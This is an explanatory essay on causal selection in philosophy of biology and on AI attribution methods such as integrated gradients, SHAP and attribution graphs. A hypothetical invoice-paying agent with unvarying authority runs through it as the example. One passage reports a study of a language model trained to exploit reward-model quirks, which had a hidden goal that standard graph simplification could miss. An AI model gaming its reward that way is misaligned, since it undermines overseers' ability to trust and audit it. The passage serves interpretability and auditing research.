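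His proposal starts from a population in which the outcome varies. An *actual difference-maker* is a factor whose variation in this population accounts for at least some of the variation in the outcome. A *potential difference-maker* is a factor that would change the outcome if somebody changed it, whether or not it varies in the population.

In classical experiments, geneticists bred red-eyed and purple-eyed fruit flies that differed in one gene and were otherwise nearly identical. Many other things could have changed a fly's eye colour, but none varied, so the gene was the only actual difference-maker. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, asks us to imagine placing one of the red-eyed flies in a different population, where all the flies have the same version of the gene but grew up at different temperatures. If temperature affects eye colour,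 it is now the actual difference-maker, even though the fly itself hasn't changed.

The match is an actual difference-maker among the invoices in the log. The agent's authority is a potential difference-maker if the agent respects it, but not a difference-maker at all if the agent ignores it.

When several factors vary at once, as they often do, Waters adds a further test, which he calls specificity. A specific cause has many possible values, each leading to a different value of the effect, like the dial on a thermostat, while an unspecific cause is more like an on-off switch. DNA is highly specific because different sequences produce different RNA molecules. For the invoice agent, the match and the authority are both switches for whether it pays. The amount on the invoice is the specific cause of its paying one supplier $412 and another $9,650.

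### Northcott's reply

Waters thought he had answered Mill, who saw no scientific basis for separating causes from background conditions. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Once we have picked a difference in a population, the facts settle which factors are its actual difference-makers.
2. Picking a difference in a population only specifies the effect that we want to explain.
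3. People choose which effects to study according to their interests, but that doesn't make the causes of those effects a matter of interest.
4. Actual difference-makers are often the factors that people call causes, and merely potential ones are often the factors they call background conditions.

If these claims are right, the distinction between causes and background conditions is often a fact about the world. Northcott agrees with most of them but denies that choosing a difference within a population only specifies the effect.

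Like Schaffer, he starts from the idea that a cause is always one value of a factor rather than another, so stating a cause includes stating what values the factor could have had. In the fruit flies, one cause of eye colour is having one version of the gene rather than the other. Another is having a certain protein available later in development rather than lacking it. Some of the flies had the other version of the gene, but none lacked the protein. The choice of population therefore not only specified the effect but also helped select the cause, because it ruled out "no protein" as an alternative before anyone looked for a cause.

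The invoice log works in the same way. An auditor who takes these 1,000 invoices as her population has chosen to explain the difference between paid and unpaid invoices within it. She has also fixed b at 1, so no analysis of the log could make authority an actual difference-maker.

Northcott's argument seems correct, but it weakens Waters's position less than one might expect. Northcott accepts that biologists may be justified in concentrating on the gene. But they can't cite the population as neutral evidence that the gene matters more than the protein.

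### Franklin-Hall's alternative

Franklin-Hall raises different objections. When a brick breaks a window, people cite the brick and ignore the absence of a wall in front of the glass, without having any population in mind. Even if they have one in mind implicitly, the theory is hard to test, because we can always suppose they had whichever population gives their answer. The theory also doesn't explain why they so regularly choose populations in which oxygen is constant.

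She proposes that a good explanation rules out few possibilities but makes the outcome much more stable. Its *cost* is measured by how many ways the world could have been that it rules out, so a more abstract explanation has a lower cost. To measure the outcome's *stability*, we imagine many small changes to the world some time before the event, let each altered world run on, and count how many still contain the event. Then we repeat the count, but insert the proposed cause into every world that lacks it. The increase is the "stability boost", and the best explanation has the largest boost for its cost.

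We can apply this to a single payment, using invented numbers for 100 slightly altered worlds. The invoice still matches an order in 60 of them. The agent still has its authority in 99, and in the one world where it doesn't, the invoice matches.

| What we insert | Worlds in which the agent pays | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | – |
| The match | 99 | 40 |
| The authority | 60 | 1 |
| Both | 100 | 41 |

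Franklin-Hall would cite the match and leave the authority in the background. Adding the authority makes the explanation longer and lets it cover only one more possible world, because the authority was very unlikely to be missing, just as oxygen was very unlikely to be missing from the forest.

Her measure depends on how easily a condition could have been absent, which a log doesn't show. Suppose the finance director had been close to revoking the agent's authority all year, so that the agent keeps it in only 50 of the 100 worlds, 30 of which also have the match. The agent then pays in those 30. Inserting the match raises this to 50, and inserting the authority raises it to 60, so the authority is now the better explanation. Yet the log could be the same, with b = 1 in every row.

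She applies the same reasoning to biology. In turtles, a low egg temperature makes an embryo male, and a slightly different position in the nest would have changed the temperature. In mammals, the corresponding factor is the presence of a Y chromosome. Both need suitable genes and a suitable environment to develop as either sex, but biologists explain sex by temperature in turtles and by chromosomes in mammals. Her account fits this practice without referring to a population.

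It is less useful for finding out whether an agent depends on something stable. In the first set of worlds, the authority gets a boost of 1 for an agent that respects it and 0 for an agent that ignores it. If the authority had been present in all 100 worlds, the boost would have been 0 for both agents. Franklin-Hall acknowledges that a stable factor can become relevant if we allow more radical changes to the world, and she takes no position on whether there is an objectively correct set of changes. So her account still involves choosing a comparison set, although the set is now made up of imaginary worlds.

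She also accepts that practical interests sometimes decide which cause people cite. Suppose an angry driver speeds along a wet road and crashes. A policeman blames the speed, a psychologist the anger and an engineer the road. Her account recommends citing all of the unstable factors together, and she thinks each expert who mentions only one does so because of their job.

### Heritability

Geneticists have a number that behaves like an attribution score, and they have argued for decades about how people misread it. This is the *heritability* of a trait in a population:

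heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1995 that the number of fingers on human hands probably has a very low heritability. Nearly everyone's genes direct the growth of ten fingers. Most people with a different number have had an accident or were exposed to something harmful in the womb.

Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 9,900 have ten fingers, 99 have lost one finger in accidents unrelated to their genes, and one has eleven fingers because of a rare genetic variant. The total variance in the number of fingers is about 0.0099. The variant accounts for about 0.0001 of that, so heritability is about 1%. The genes that everybody shares don't contribute to this figure, even though nobody would have hands without them.

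Now suppose the town had avoided all 99 accidents. Only the one person with eleven fingers would differ from the rest, and heritability would be 100%, even though genes build hands the same way in both versions of the town.

Block also gives an example of the opposite mistake. When American women wore earrings and men did not, wearing earrings was highly heritable, because a chromosomal difference separated almost everyone who wore them from almost everyone who didn't. That heritability doesn't show that chromosomes produce a taste for earrings regardless of fashion.

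Richard Lewontin had made the general argument in 1974. Heritability comes from the *analysis of variance*, a statistical method that divides the variation in an outcome into shares for different factors. Lewontin objected that these shares describe a particular population in a particular range of environments, and that people were treating them as an analysis of causes. The difficulty is worst when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a grower plants equal numbers of two strains in two soils, and they reach these heights:

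| Strain | Poor soil | Rich soil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cm | 100 cm | 70 cm |
| B | 60 cm | 80 cm | 70 cm |

The analysis of variance attributes 80% of the variation to the soil, 20% to the interaction of soil and strain, and none to the strain alone. Yet swapping one strain for the other changes the height by 20 cm in either soil. The change is in opposite directions in the two soils, so it cancels in the averages. If the grower had used only rich soil, the analysis would have attributed all of the variation to strain and none to soil. So a factor can score zero because it never varies, or because it varies and its effects cancel. To learn what the strain does, the grower needs the whole table, which biologists call a *norm of reaction*.

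An auditor with the invoice log is like a grower with only one column: all of the variance in payments goes to the match.

### Choosing a comparison set

Waters and Northcott agree that once the population and the difference to explain are fixed, the difference-makers are a matter of fact. An auditor can't make authority an actual difference-maker for the log by caring about it more. They disagree about the choice of population and difference, and Northcott's position is stronger, because the comparison set needs its own justification, which has to come from the question being asked. The log is a suitable comparison set for explaining why some suppliers were paid and others weren't, but not for determining whether the agent would stop if it lost its authority.

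People may not notice that they have made a choice. *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that what scientists aim to explain already depends on the causes that earlier research picked out and that their methods can detect. The paper is about genetics, but the same thing could happen in an audit. A company that keeps detailed records of invoices but none of changes to the agent's permissions will tend to ask about invoices.

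Even if we count only actual differences, we still have to choose a population. Some of the 1961 experiments that helped decipher the genetic code involved no genetic variation, and one critic of Waters objected that the scientists still credited genes. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters by suggesting that the relevant population was organisms outside the laboratory, whose genes do vary. That may save his definition, but it also supports Northcott, since the answer now depends on which of two real populations we choose.

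The same article criticises Waters for a different reason. Cells use molecules called transfer RNA to translate genes into proteins. Biologists long treated these molecules as background because their potential to change proteins seemed irrelevant to actual life. Then Peter Schultz's laboratory turned this potential difference-maker into an actual one by engineering new transfer RNAs, which let cells build proteins from ingredients outside the usual twenty amino acids. A company can do the same for its invoice agent by running a copy with the authority withdrawn, to fill in the table rows that the log leaves empty.

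## Gradients and paths from a baseline

An auditor who can run the agent, and not just read its log, can test how its output would respond to changes that never occurred. One way that takes little computation is to find the *gradient*. For each input, this is the slope of the output at the case in question, or how fast the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. The slope comes from the agent's formula, not from differences between logged cases, so an input that never varies in the log can still have a large slope.

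### Slopes at a single case

For the agent that computes f(a, b) = a·b, the slope is b with respect to the match and a with respect to the authority. At a paid invoice, both slopes are 1. For the agent that ignores its authority, g(a, b) = a, the slopes are 1 and 0. The gradient at one paid invoice therefore distinguishes the two agents, which 1,000 log entries could not do.

This only works if the formula's behaviour near b = 1 is a good guide to its value at b = 0. An agent either has authority or doesn't, but a neural network works with continuous numbers and will return an output for b = 0.99. For example, an agent could compute h(a, b) = a + ab(1 − b). The second term is zero at both b = 0 and b = 1, so this agent pays every matching invoice, with or without authority. Yet its slope for authority is −1 at a = b = 1, which would wrongly suggest that authority matters.

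The opposite error is *saturation*, in which small changes to an input no longer change the output, although large ones would. Suppose the agent pays with probability p = σ(20(a + b − 1.5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is nearly the same rule as a·b, since p is 0.99995 when both conditions hold and at most 0.00005 otherwise. The slope for each input is 20·p(1 − p), or about 0.0009 when both conditions hold. Withdrawing the authority changes the probability by about 1,100 times the amount calculated from that slope.

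The match has the same tiny slope, even though it varies in the log and separates paid invoices from refused ones. Saturation therefore depends on where the case lies on the sigmoid, which is flattest where the agent is most certain, and not on whether an input is constant.

In this example the auditor could avoid the problem by using the slope of the sigmoid's input, 20(a + b − 1.5). That slope is 20 for both a and b. But saturation can also occur deeper inside a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the slope at x = 2 is exactly zero.

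### Multiplying the slope by the input

A slope also doesn't say how much an input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. To get these contributions, we multiply each slope by the value of the input:

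gradient × input for input i = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

This gives the match and the authority a score of 1 each for a paid invoice. The scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, so they aren't shares of the payment.

More seriously, any input with the value 0 scores zero, however steep its slope. Suppose the developers had recorded suspension instead of authority, with s = 0 when the agent may pay and s = 1 when it may not. The agent then computes a·(1 − s). At a paid invoice the slope for s is −1, but the score is 0 × (−1) = 0. Authority's score has dropped from 1 to 0 because the developers recorded it differently, although the agent behaves the same way.

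Multiplying the gradient by the input also hides missing conditions. If an invoice matches (a = 1) but the agent lacks authority (b = 0), the slopes of a·b are 0 for the match and 1 for the authority, which correctly shows that the lack of authority blocked payment. Gradient × input is zero for both.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed *integrated gradients* to deal with saturation. The user chooses a *baseline*, a single reference input x′ that stands for the absence of information. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies it by the distance the input has moved:

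integrated gradient for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For a·b with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α). The slope for the match at each point is α, which averages 1/2 from 0 to 1. The match changes by 1 along the line, so it scores 1/2, and so does the authority. With baseline (0, 1), the authority stays at 1 along the line, so it scores 0. The slope for the match is then always 1, so the match scores 1.

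| Baseline (match, authority) | Agent that respects authority: match | Authority | Agent that ignores authority: match | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in each row add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over sampled points, usually 20 to 300, and completeness provides a check on the arithmetic. The method handles the steep sigmoid well. The line from (0, 0) passes through the region where the probability climbs, and each input scores about 1/2.

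But an input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, because the method multiplies its average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero. Authority is at its baseline here, so the middle row can't distinguish the two agents. The plain gradient could, because it doesn't multiply the slope by this difference.

The axioms behind the method permit this. One requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on. Another requires a non-zero score for a feature if it is the only one that differs between the baseline and the input and the outputs differ. Under both axioms, a feature that the function depends on can still score zero, including when its value matches the baseline.

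An input can also score zero even when it differs from its baseline and the output depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose an agent pays as much of each invoice as its spending limit allows, so that it pays min(amount, limit). With a $400 invoice and a $10,000 limit, the amount is always below the limit on the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to these values, so the slope with respect to the limit is zero. The amount gets all $400 of the credit and the limit gets none, although a limit of zero would have stopped the payment. If the baseline keeps the amount at $400 and sets only the limit to zero, the limit gets all $400.

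Even the equal split in the top row of the table depends on the path. If we start at (0, 0) and switch on the authority before the match, the output doesn't change until we switch on the match, so the match gets all the credit. In the reverse order, the authority gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. That is a good reason to prefer the straight line once we have chosen a baseline, but it doesn't help us choose one.

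### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero and which conveys "a complete absence of signal". The invoice agent that respects its authority pays nothing at any of the three baselines in the table, so the first requirement doesn't narrow the choice. The second requirement favours (0, 0). But an auditor might easily blank out the invoice and leave the standing instructions in place, which means choosing (0, 1). The instructions would then score zero however the agent used them.

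The usual baseline for images is all black, so black pixels equal their baseline values and score zero, even if a network recognises a penguin partly by its black back. Ancona, Öztireli and their co-authors point out that the baseline has to be a possible input, so a real value can coincide with the placeholder for a missing one. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they coded the background as −1 and the pen strokes as 1, with a grey baseline of 0. In one network, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of a handwritten zero. This makes sense because a stroke there would suggest another digit. If the background had been coded as 0, those pixels would have scored zero by definition.

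Language models replace each word with a list of numbers, and the usual baseline sets all of these to zero. Real words don't have all-zero lists, so a sentence that appears in every prompt, such as the clause giving an agent its authority, can get a non-zero score. But any text that users leave unchanged in the baseline scores zero, even if the system needs it. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system, they zeroed every word except the markers for the start and end of the sentence, so the markers scored zero. Some later methods average over many reference inputs, but a condition that is the same in the prompt and all the references still scores zero.

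### Where bias terms go

A typical unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and then adds a fixed number, its *bias*, which is not itself an input. In the single-unit version of the invoice agent, ReLU(a + b − 1), the bias is −1. A bias works like a weight on an imaginary input that always equals 1. An input that is always 1, as authority is in the log, therefore works like a bias.

With a bias of 0, that agent would pay every invoice. The scores at a matching invoice are as follows, with the match first and the authority second:

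| Method | Scores with bias −1 | Scores with bias 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input, with a score for the bias | 1, 1, and −1 for the bias | 1, 1, and 0 for the bias |

Gradient × input gives a working agent and a badly broken one identical scores. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) reflects the bias only indirectly, by lowering the scores of the inputs. With a baseline of (0, 1), the two agents again get identical scores, because the method divides up only the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. The two agents' outputs at that baseline are 0 and 1, so reporting them with the scores would reveal the fault.

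*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, another method that Ancona and colleagues analyse, works backwards through the network and divides each unit's output among its inputs in proportion to how much each adds to the total. The total includes the bias, so some of the output can be assigned to the bias instead of to any input. In a network of ReLU units, the input scores equal those from gradient × input.

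The bottom row of the table gives that share a score of its own. A ReLU either passes on what it receives or blocks it. Once we know which units are passing, the output is a sum of terms, each of which is an input or a bias multiplied by the weights on its route to the output. If we write cⱼ for the biases:

F(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σ cⱼ · ∂F/∂cⱼ

Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret based their 2019 method, FullGrad, on this identity. It accounts for the whole output without a baseline, and it also scores the network's biases, fixed numbers that input scores leave out. In image networks, many biases act at particular positions, so their scores can be drawn over the picture along with the pixel scores.

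These scores are still slopes, however, and a slope can be zero. For the unit with bias −1 and an invoice that doesn't match, the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. This is exactly where the ReLU switches on, and standard software takes the slope there to be 0. Every score is then zero, including the bias's, although the bias is the only thing preventing the payment. A bias's score also doesn't show what the bias represents, which might be a rule that somebody meant the network to learn or something that happened to be true throughout its training.

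### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have extended this kind of analysis to the internal steps of language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for part of the model, built from millions of *features*, which are internal quantities that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as basketball. Only a small fraction are active at any point in a text. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph* that links the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next word. Each link has a strength:

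strength of link = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight is the slope of the target's total input with respect to the source, with the model's other non-linear steps frozen. So each link is a gradient × input score between two internal parts, with an implied baseline of zero. The graph describes the substitute model, which can differ from the original, so the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

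A feature can appear in a graph even if it doesn't vary. The same team studied a model that colleagues had trained to exploit quirks in the *reward models* that score a language model's answers during training. One quirk was giving higher scores to poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task. A feature representing these quirks was active in all 100 short conversations that the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

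Researchers can still lose such features when they simplify a graph. Ameisen and colleagues say their diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem when the model is adding two numbers. They suggest that future work compare a family of prompts and exclude whatever is present in all of them. That would help explain why the model answers 95 and not 96. In the model with the hidden goal, though, using this method on a family of conversations would have removed the feature that mattered most.

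Biases are harder to find in these graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a public library for making such graphs. The substitute components have bias terms, but the graph has points only for inputs, features, candidate outputs and errors, meaning whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The library can also be used to explain the difference between two candidate words' scores, and so why the model produced one rather than the other. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out of this difference.

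A later method for explaining *attention*, the mechanism that controls which earlier words a model draws information from, does give biases their own terms. The original graphs did not explain attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph showed that it had copied the letter from the list, but not why it had picked that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, with a bias and an error term on each side. They found that some attention components lean towards correct answers "at all times" because of a bias, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The constant part of this tendency would have been hard to see without a separate bias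 term. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting language models, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention and list what drives it.

### The default "can't answer" circuit

By default the graphs show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. It apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, with input coming partly from features that are active whenever a prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant. This suggests that declining to answer is the model's default.

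For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for familiar people and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" group, so a standard graph of that prompt would leave the group out, even though the answer depended on its suppression. In a study of only famous athletes, the group would have been suppressed in every case and missing from every graph. Ameisen and colleagues report finding the relevant features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

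The team then tested the explanation by changing the features directly. Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, apparently at random. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer, and the interventions that worked often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably real but incomplete.

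The comparison of names also held the conversational format constant, so it can't show the format's effect. Without that format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The wording changed too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the format, but it is consistent with the format switching the default on.

Each contrast came from a guess about what might matter. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues don't yet have a reliable way to pick out the important ones without such a guess. They mention removing active features one at a time as a possible way to see which inactive ones switch on. The guess is easier for the invoice agent, because the company knows that it can withdraw the agent's authority. An auditor could trace the same matching invoice twice, once with the authority clause in the prompt and once with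 the authority withdrawn, and look for features active in only one of the two graphs.

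## Shapley values, permutation and variance measures

We can also compare a case with many reference cases and average the results, whereas integrated gradients use a single baseline. The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It is by far the most common explanation method in the sciences, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). People usually take the reference cases from their own data. For our auditor that is the log, so an input that never varied in the log scores zero whatever the agent does with it.

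### The Shapley value of an input

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each gets credit for how much earnings rise when they join. A member's *Shapley value* is their average credit over all possible joining orders.

For a model, the inputs are the team and the output is the earnings. Write v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S have joined. With d inputs, the score of input i is

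φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S join before i. If there are only two inputs, a and b, then a joins first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

φₐ = ½[v(a) − v(∅)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(b)]

Here v(∅) is the output before any input has joined. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three axioms. Inputs that always add the same amount get equal scores. A *dummy*, which never adds anything, gets zero. When two games are added together, each input's scores add up too. The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the whole total that satisfies all three.

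A model can't usually run with an input missing, so we have to decide what v(S) means. The usual solution is a *background distribution*, the set of reference inputs that supplies replacement values. We keep the actual values x for the inputs in S, take the rest from a randomly drawn reference case R, and average the output over many draws:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, R_rest)]

This is the *marginal* version of the value function v. A *conditional* version uses only the reference cases that match x on the inputs in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions give the same scores when the inputs are independent, but generally give different scores otherwise.

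The choice matters to an auditor because the conditional version can credit an input the model ignores. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a removal company whose model recommends every male applicant, regardless of lifting ability. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, half of all applicants are good at lifting, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, because lifting well implies being a man in this data. The marginal version gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability 0.

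The marginal version mixes input values from different cases, so it can run the model on combinations that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could exploit this with a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but behaves fairly on the unrealistic ones.

### Why a constant input scores zero

Suppose input i has the value c in every reference case and in the case we are explaining. Take any set S that leaves out i.

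1. To compute v(S), we fill in input i from a reference case, so it gets the value c.
2. To compute v(S ∪ {i}), we fill in input i from the case we are explaining, so it gets the value c again.
3. For every draw, the model therefore receives identical inputs both times and returns identical outputs. So v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S).
4. This holds for every S, so φᵢ is a weighted average of zeros, which is zero.

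The proof holds for any model. It also holds for the conditional version, because input i equals c in every reference case, so conditioning on that value excludes none of them. The score is exactly zero, and adding more reference cases with the same value of input i won't change it.

The same steps give a stronger result. Input i is set to c in every run of the model, so *all* of the scores depend only on how the model behaves when i equals c. Two models that agree whenever i equals c therefore get identical scores for every input, even if they differ greatly for other values of i. In Shapley's terms, authority is a dummy in the game built from the log, even for an agent that would stop paying without it.

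The linear case makes this easy to see. If f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, then adding input i replaces its average contribution with its actual one, and its score is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

where E[Xᵢ] is its average in the background. Suppose an agent computes 3a + 50b and pays if the result is above 50, which happens only when both conditions hold. If we explain that number for a paid invoice with the log as background, the match scores 3 × (1 − ½) = 1.5 and the authority scores 50 × (1 − 1) = 0. A weight of 5,000 would also score 0.

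### The invoice agent with two backgrounds

To score a paid invoice for the agent that computes a·b, the auditor could use the log as background, or she could build test cases in which half of the invoices match an order and the agent independently has authority half of the time.

| Inputs that have joined | v with the log | v with the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Match | 1 | 1/2 |
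| Authority | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the log, the match scores ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2, and the authority scores ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. With the test cases, the match and the authority each score ½(½ − ¼) + ½(1 − ½) = 3/8.

An agent that ignores its authority gets 1/2 for the match and 0 for the authority with either background. The test cases therefore distinguish the two agents, but the log does not. However, the auditor has to run the agent without authority to fill in the last column, and the Shapley formula then summarises the results.

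If a share p of the reference invoices match and the agent has authority in an independent share q of them, the authority's score is

φ_b = ½(1 − q)(1 + p)

With p = ½ and authority missing in one reference case in 1,000, the score is 0.00075. The agent needs its authority as much as before, but the score is tiny because so few reference cases lack it. A ranking of inputs by score would put authority last. In Cheng and Novick's experiments, by contrast, how common a varying factor was made no noticeable difference to whether people called it a cause.

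Merrick and Taly found a near-constant of this kind in real data. Their model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and they explained a low prediction for a well-educated person who, like over 90% of the people in the data, had no capital gains. Capital gains scored −0.03 with the data as background, but −0.79 with a background that drew every input uniformly from its whole range, so that nearly all reference cases had some capital gains. Merrick and Taly regard the larger number as an artefact of irrelevant comparisons. That is reasonable when explaining why this person's prediction is lower than other people's, but the number also reflects how strongly the model responds to an input that is the same for most people in the data.

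The log works better as a background when the case being explained is unusual. Suppose the company suspends the agent's authority, a matching invoice arrives, and the agent doesn't pay it. Against the log, the match scores +1/4 and the authority scores −3/4. These add up to −1/2, the difference between the output of 0 and the average of 1/2. So SHAP can identify a missing condition once a case occurs without it.

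The scores also depend on which inputs the auditor lists. Kumar and colleagues point out that under the conditional version, adding an exact copy of an input changes every input's share. If the test cases record the authority in two fields that always hold the same value, the match's share rises from 3/8 to 5/12 and each authority field gets 1/6. The authority's total falls from 3/8 to 1/3, although the agent hasn't changed.

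### Permutation importance and Sobol indices

Shapley values explain one case at a time, while other measures describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. One of these, *permutation importance*, is the increase in error from shuffling one column, as in the "model reliance" test of Fisher and colleagues. Measured by mean squared error, which is the proportion of wrong decisions when outputs are 0 or 1, permutation importance is about 1/2 for the match on the log and 0 for the authority.

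*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

We compute it by predicting the output Y from input i alone and comparing the variance of those predictions with the variance of Y. On the log, the match predicts every payment perfectly, so its index is 1. The best prediction from the authority is always 1/2, so the predictions don't vary and its index is 0.

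| Measure | Match, log | Authority, log | Match, test cases | Authority, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for a paid invoice | 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Permutation importance | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First-order Sobol index | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the test cases, the first-order indices add up to 2/3. The other third comes from the interaction between the two inputs, because the match makes a difference only when the agent has authority. An input's *total* index includes its interactions, so it can detect an input whose effects cancel on average, like the two plant strains that did better in different soils. It can't detect an input that never varies, since that input contributes nothing to the variance, alone or in combination.

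### Background distributions as foils

Merrick and Taly proved that the marginal Shapley scores for a whole background are the average of the scores we would get by comparing the case with each reference input separately. For a paid invoice and an agent that respects its authority, there are four possible comparisons:

| Reference case | Match | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| No match, authority | 1 | 0 |
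| Match, no authority | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Each column averages 3/8, which is the score with the test cases. The log contains only the first and last kinds of reference case, and the authority scores 0 against both.

Each reference case is a foil in Lipton's sense. Merrick and Taly connect this with norm theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in 1986 that people judge an event against the normal alternatives it brings to mind. Merrick and Taly recommend writing down the contrastive question before choosing a background to fit it. For example, if a grading program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, not with every essay graded.

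They tried this on a model that estimates the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. They assumed the lender accepts the safest 15% of applications. One applicant with a high income scored 0.28, which was above the cut-off.

| Background | Average output | Recently opened accounts | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
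| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The number of recently opened accounts is the main reason in both rows. But with all applicants as the background, the lender would have no reason to mention credit score, income or debt, even though these partly separate this applicant from the people who got loans. The effects are small but much larger than the sampling error, which was below 0.001.

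A different background can also reverse the sign of a score. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) explained a model's estimate of a goalkeeper's market value. His rating of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes raised his estimated value a lot compared with all footballers, most of whom aren't goalkeepers, and less compared with other goalkeepers. It lowered his estimated value compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. Someone advising him on what to practise would need this last comparison.

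Kumar and colleagues object that the standard background may be a foil nobody has in mind. If the background is the whole dataset, the scores explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, which may not occur in any case. In the invoice log the average is 1/2, but the agent never pays half an invoice, and no auditor would ask why it paid this one in full rather than half. Comparing with one real case at a time avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the cases. Averaging over several brings back Northcott's worry about foils that don't belong together, because 3/8 combines the answers to four different questions.

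Averages can also hide a large effect. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average score of only 3, for a prediction of 210 rentals. It had the largest score of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but some of those scores were positive and others negative, so they cancelled in the average. Looking at the individual scores reveals this cancellation, but it doesn't help with a constant, which scores zero in every comparison.

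### When zero is the right answer

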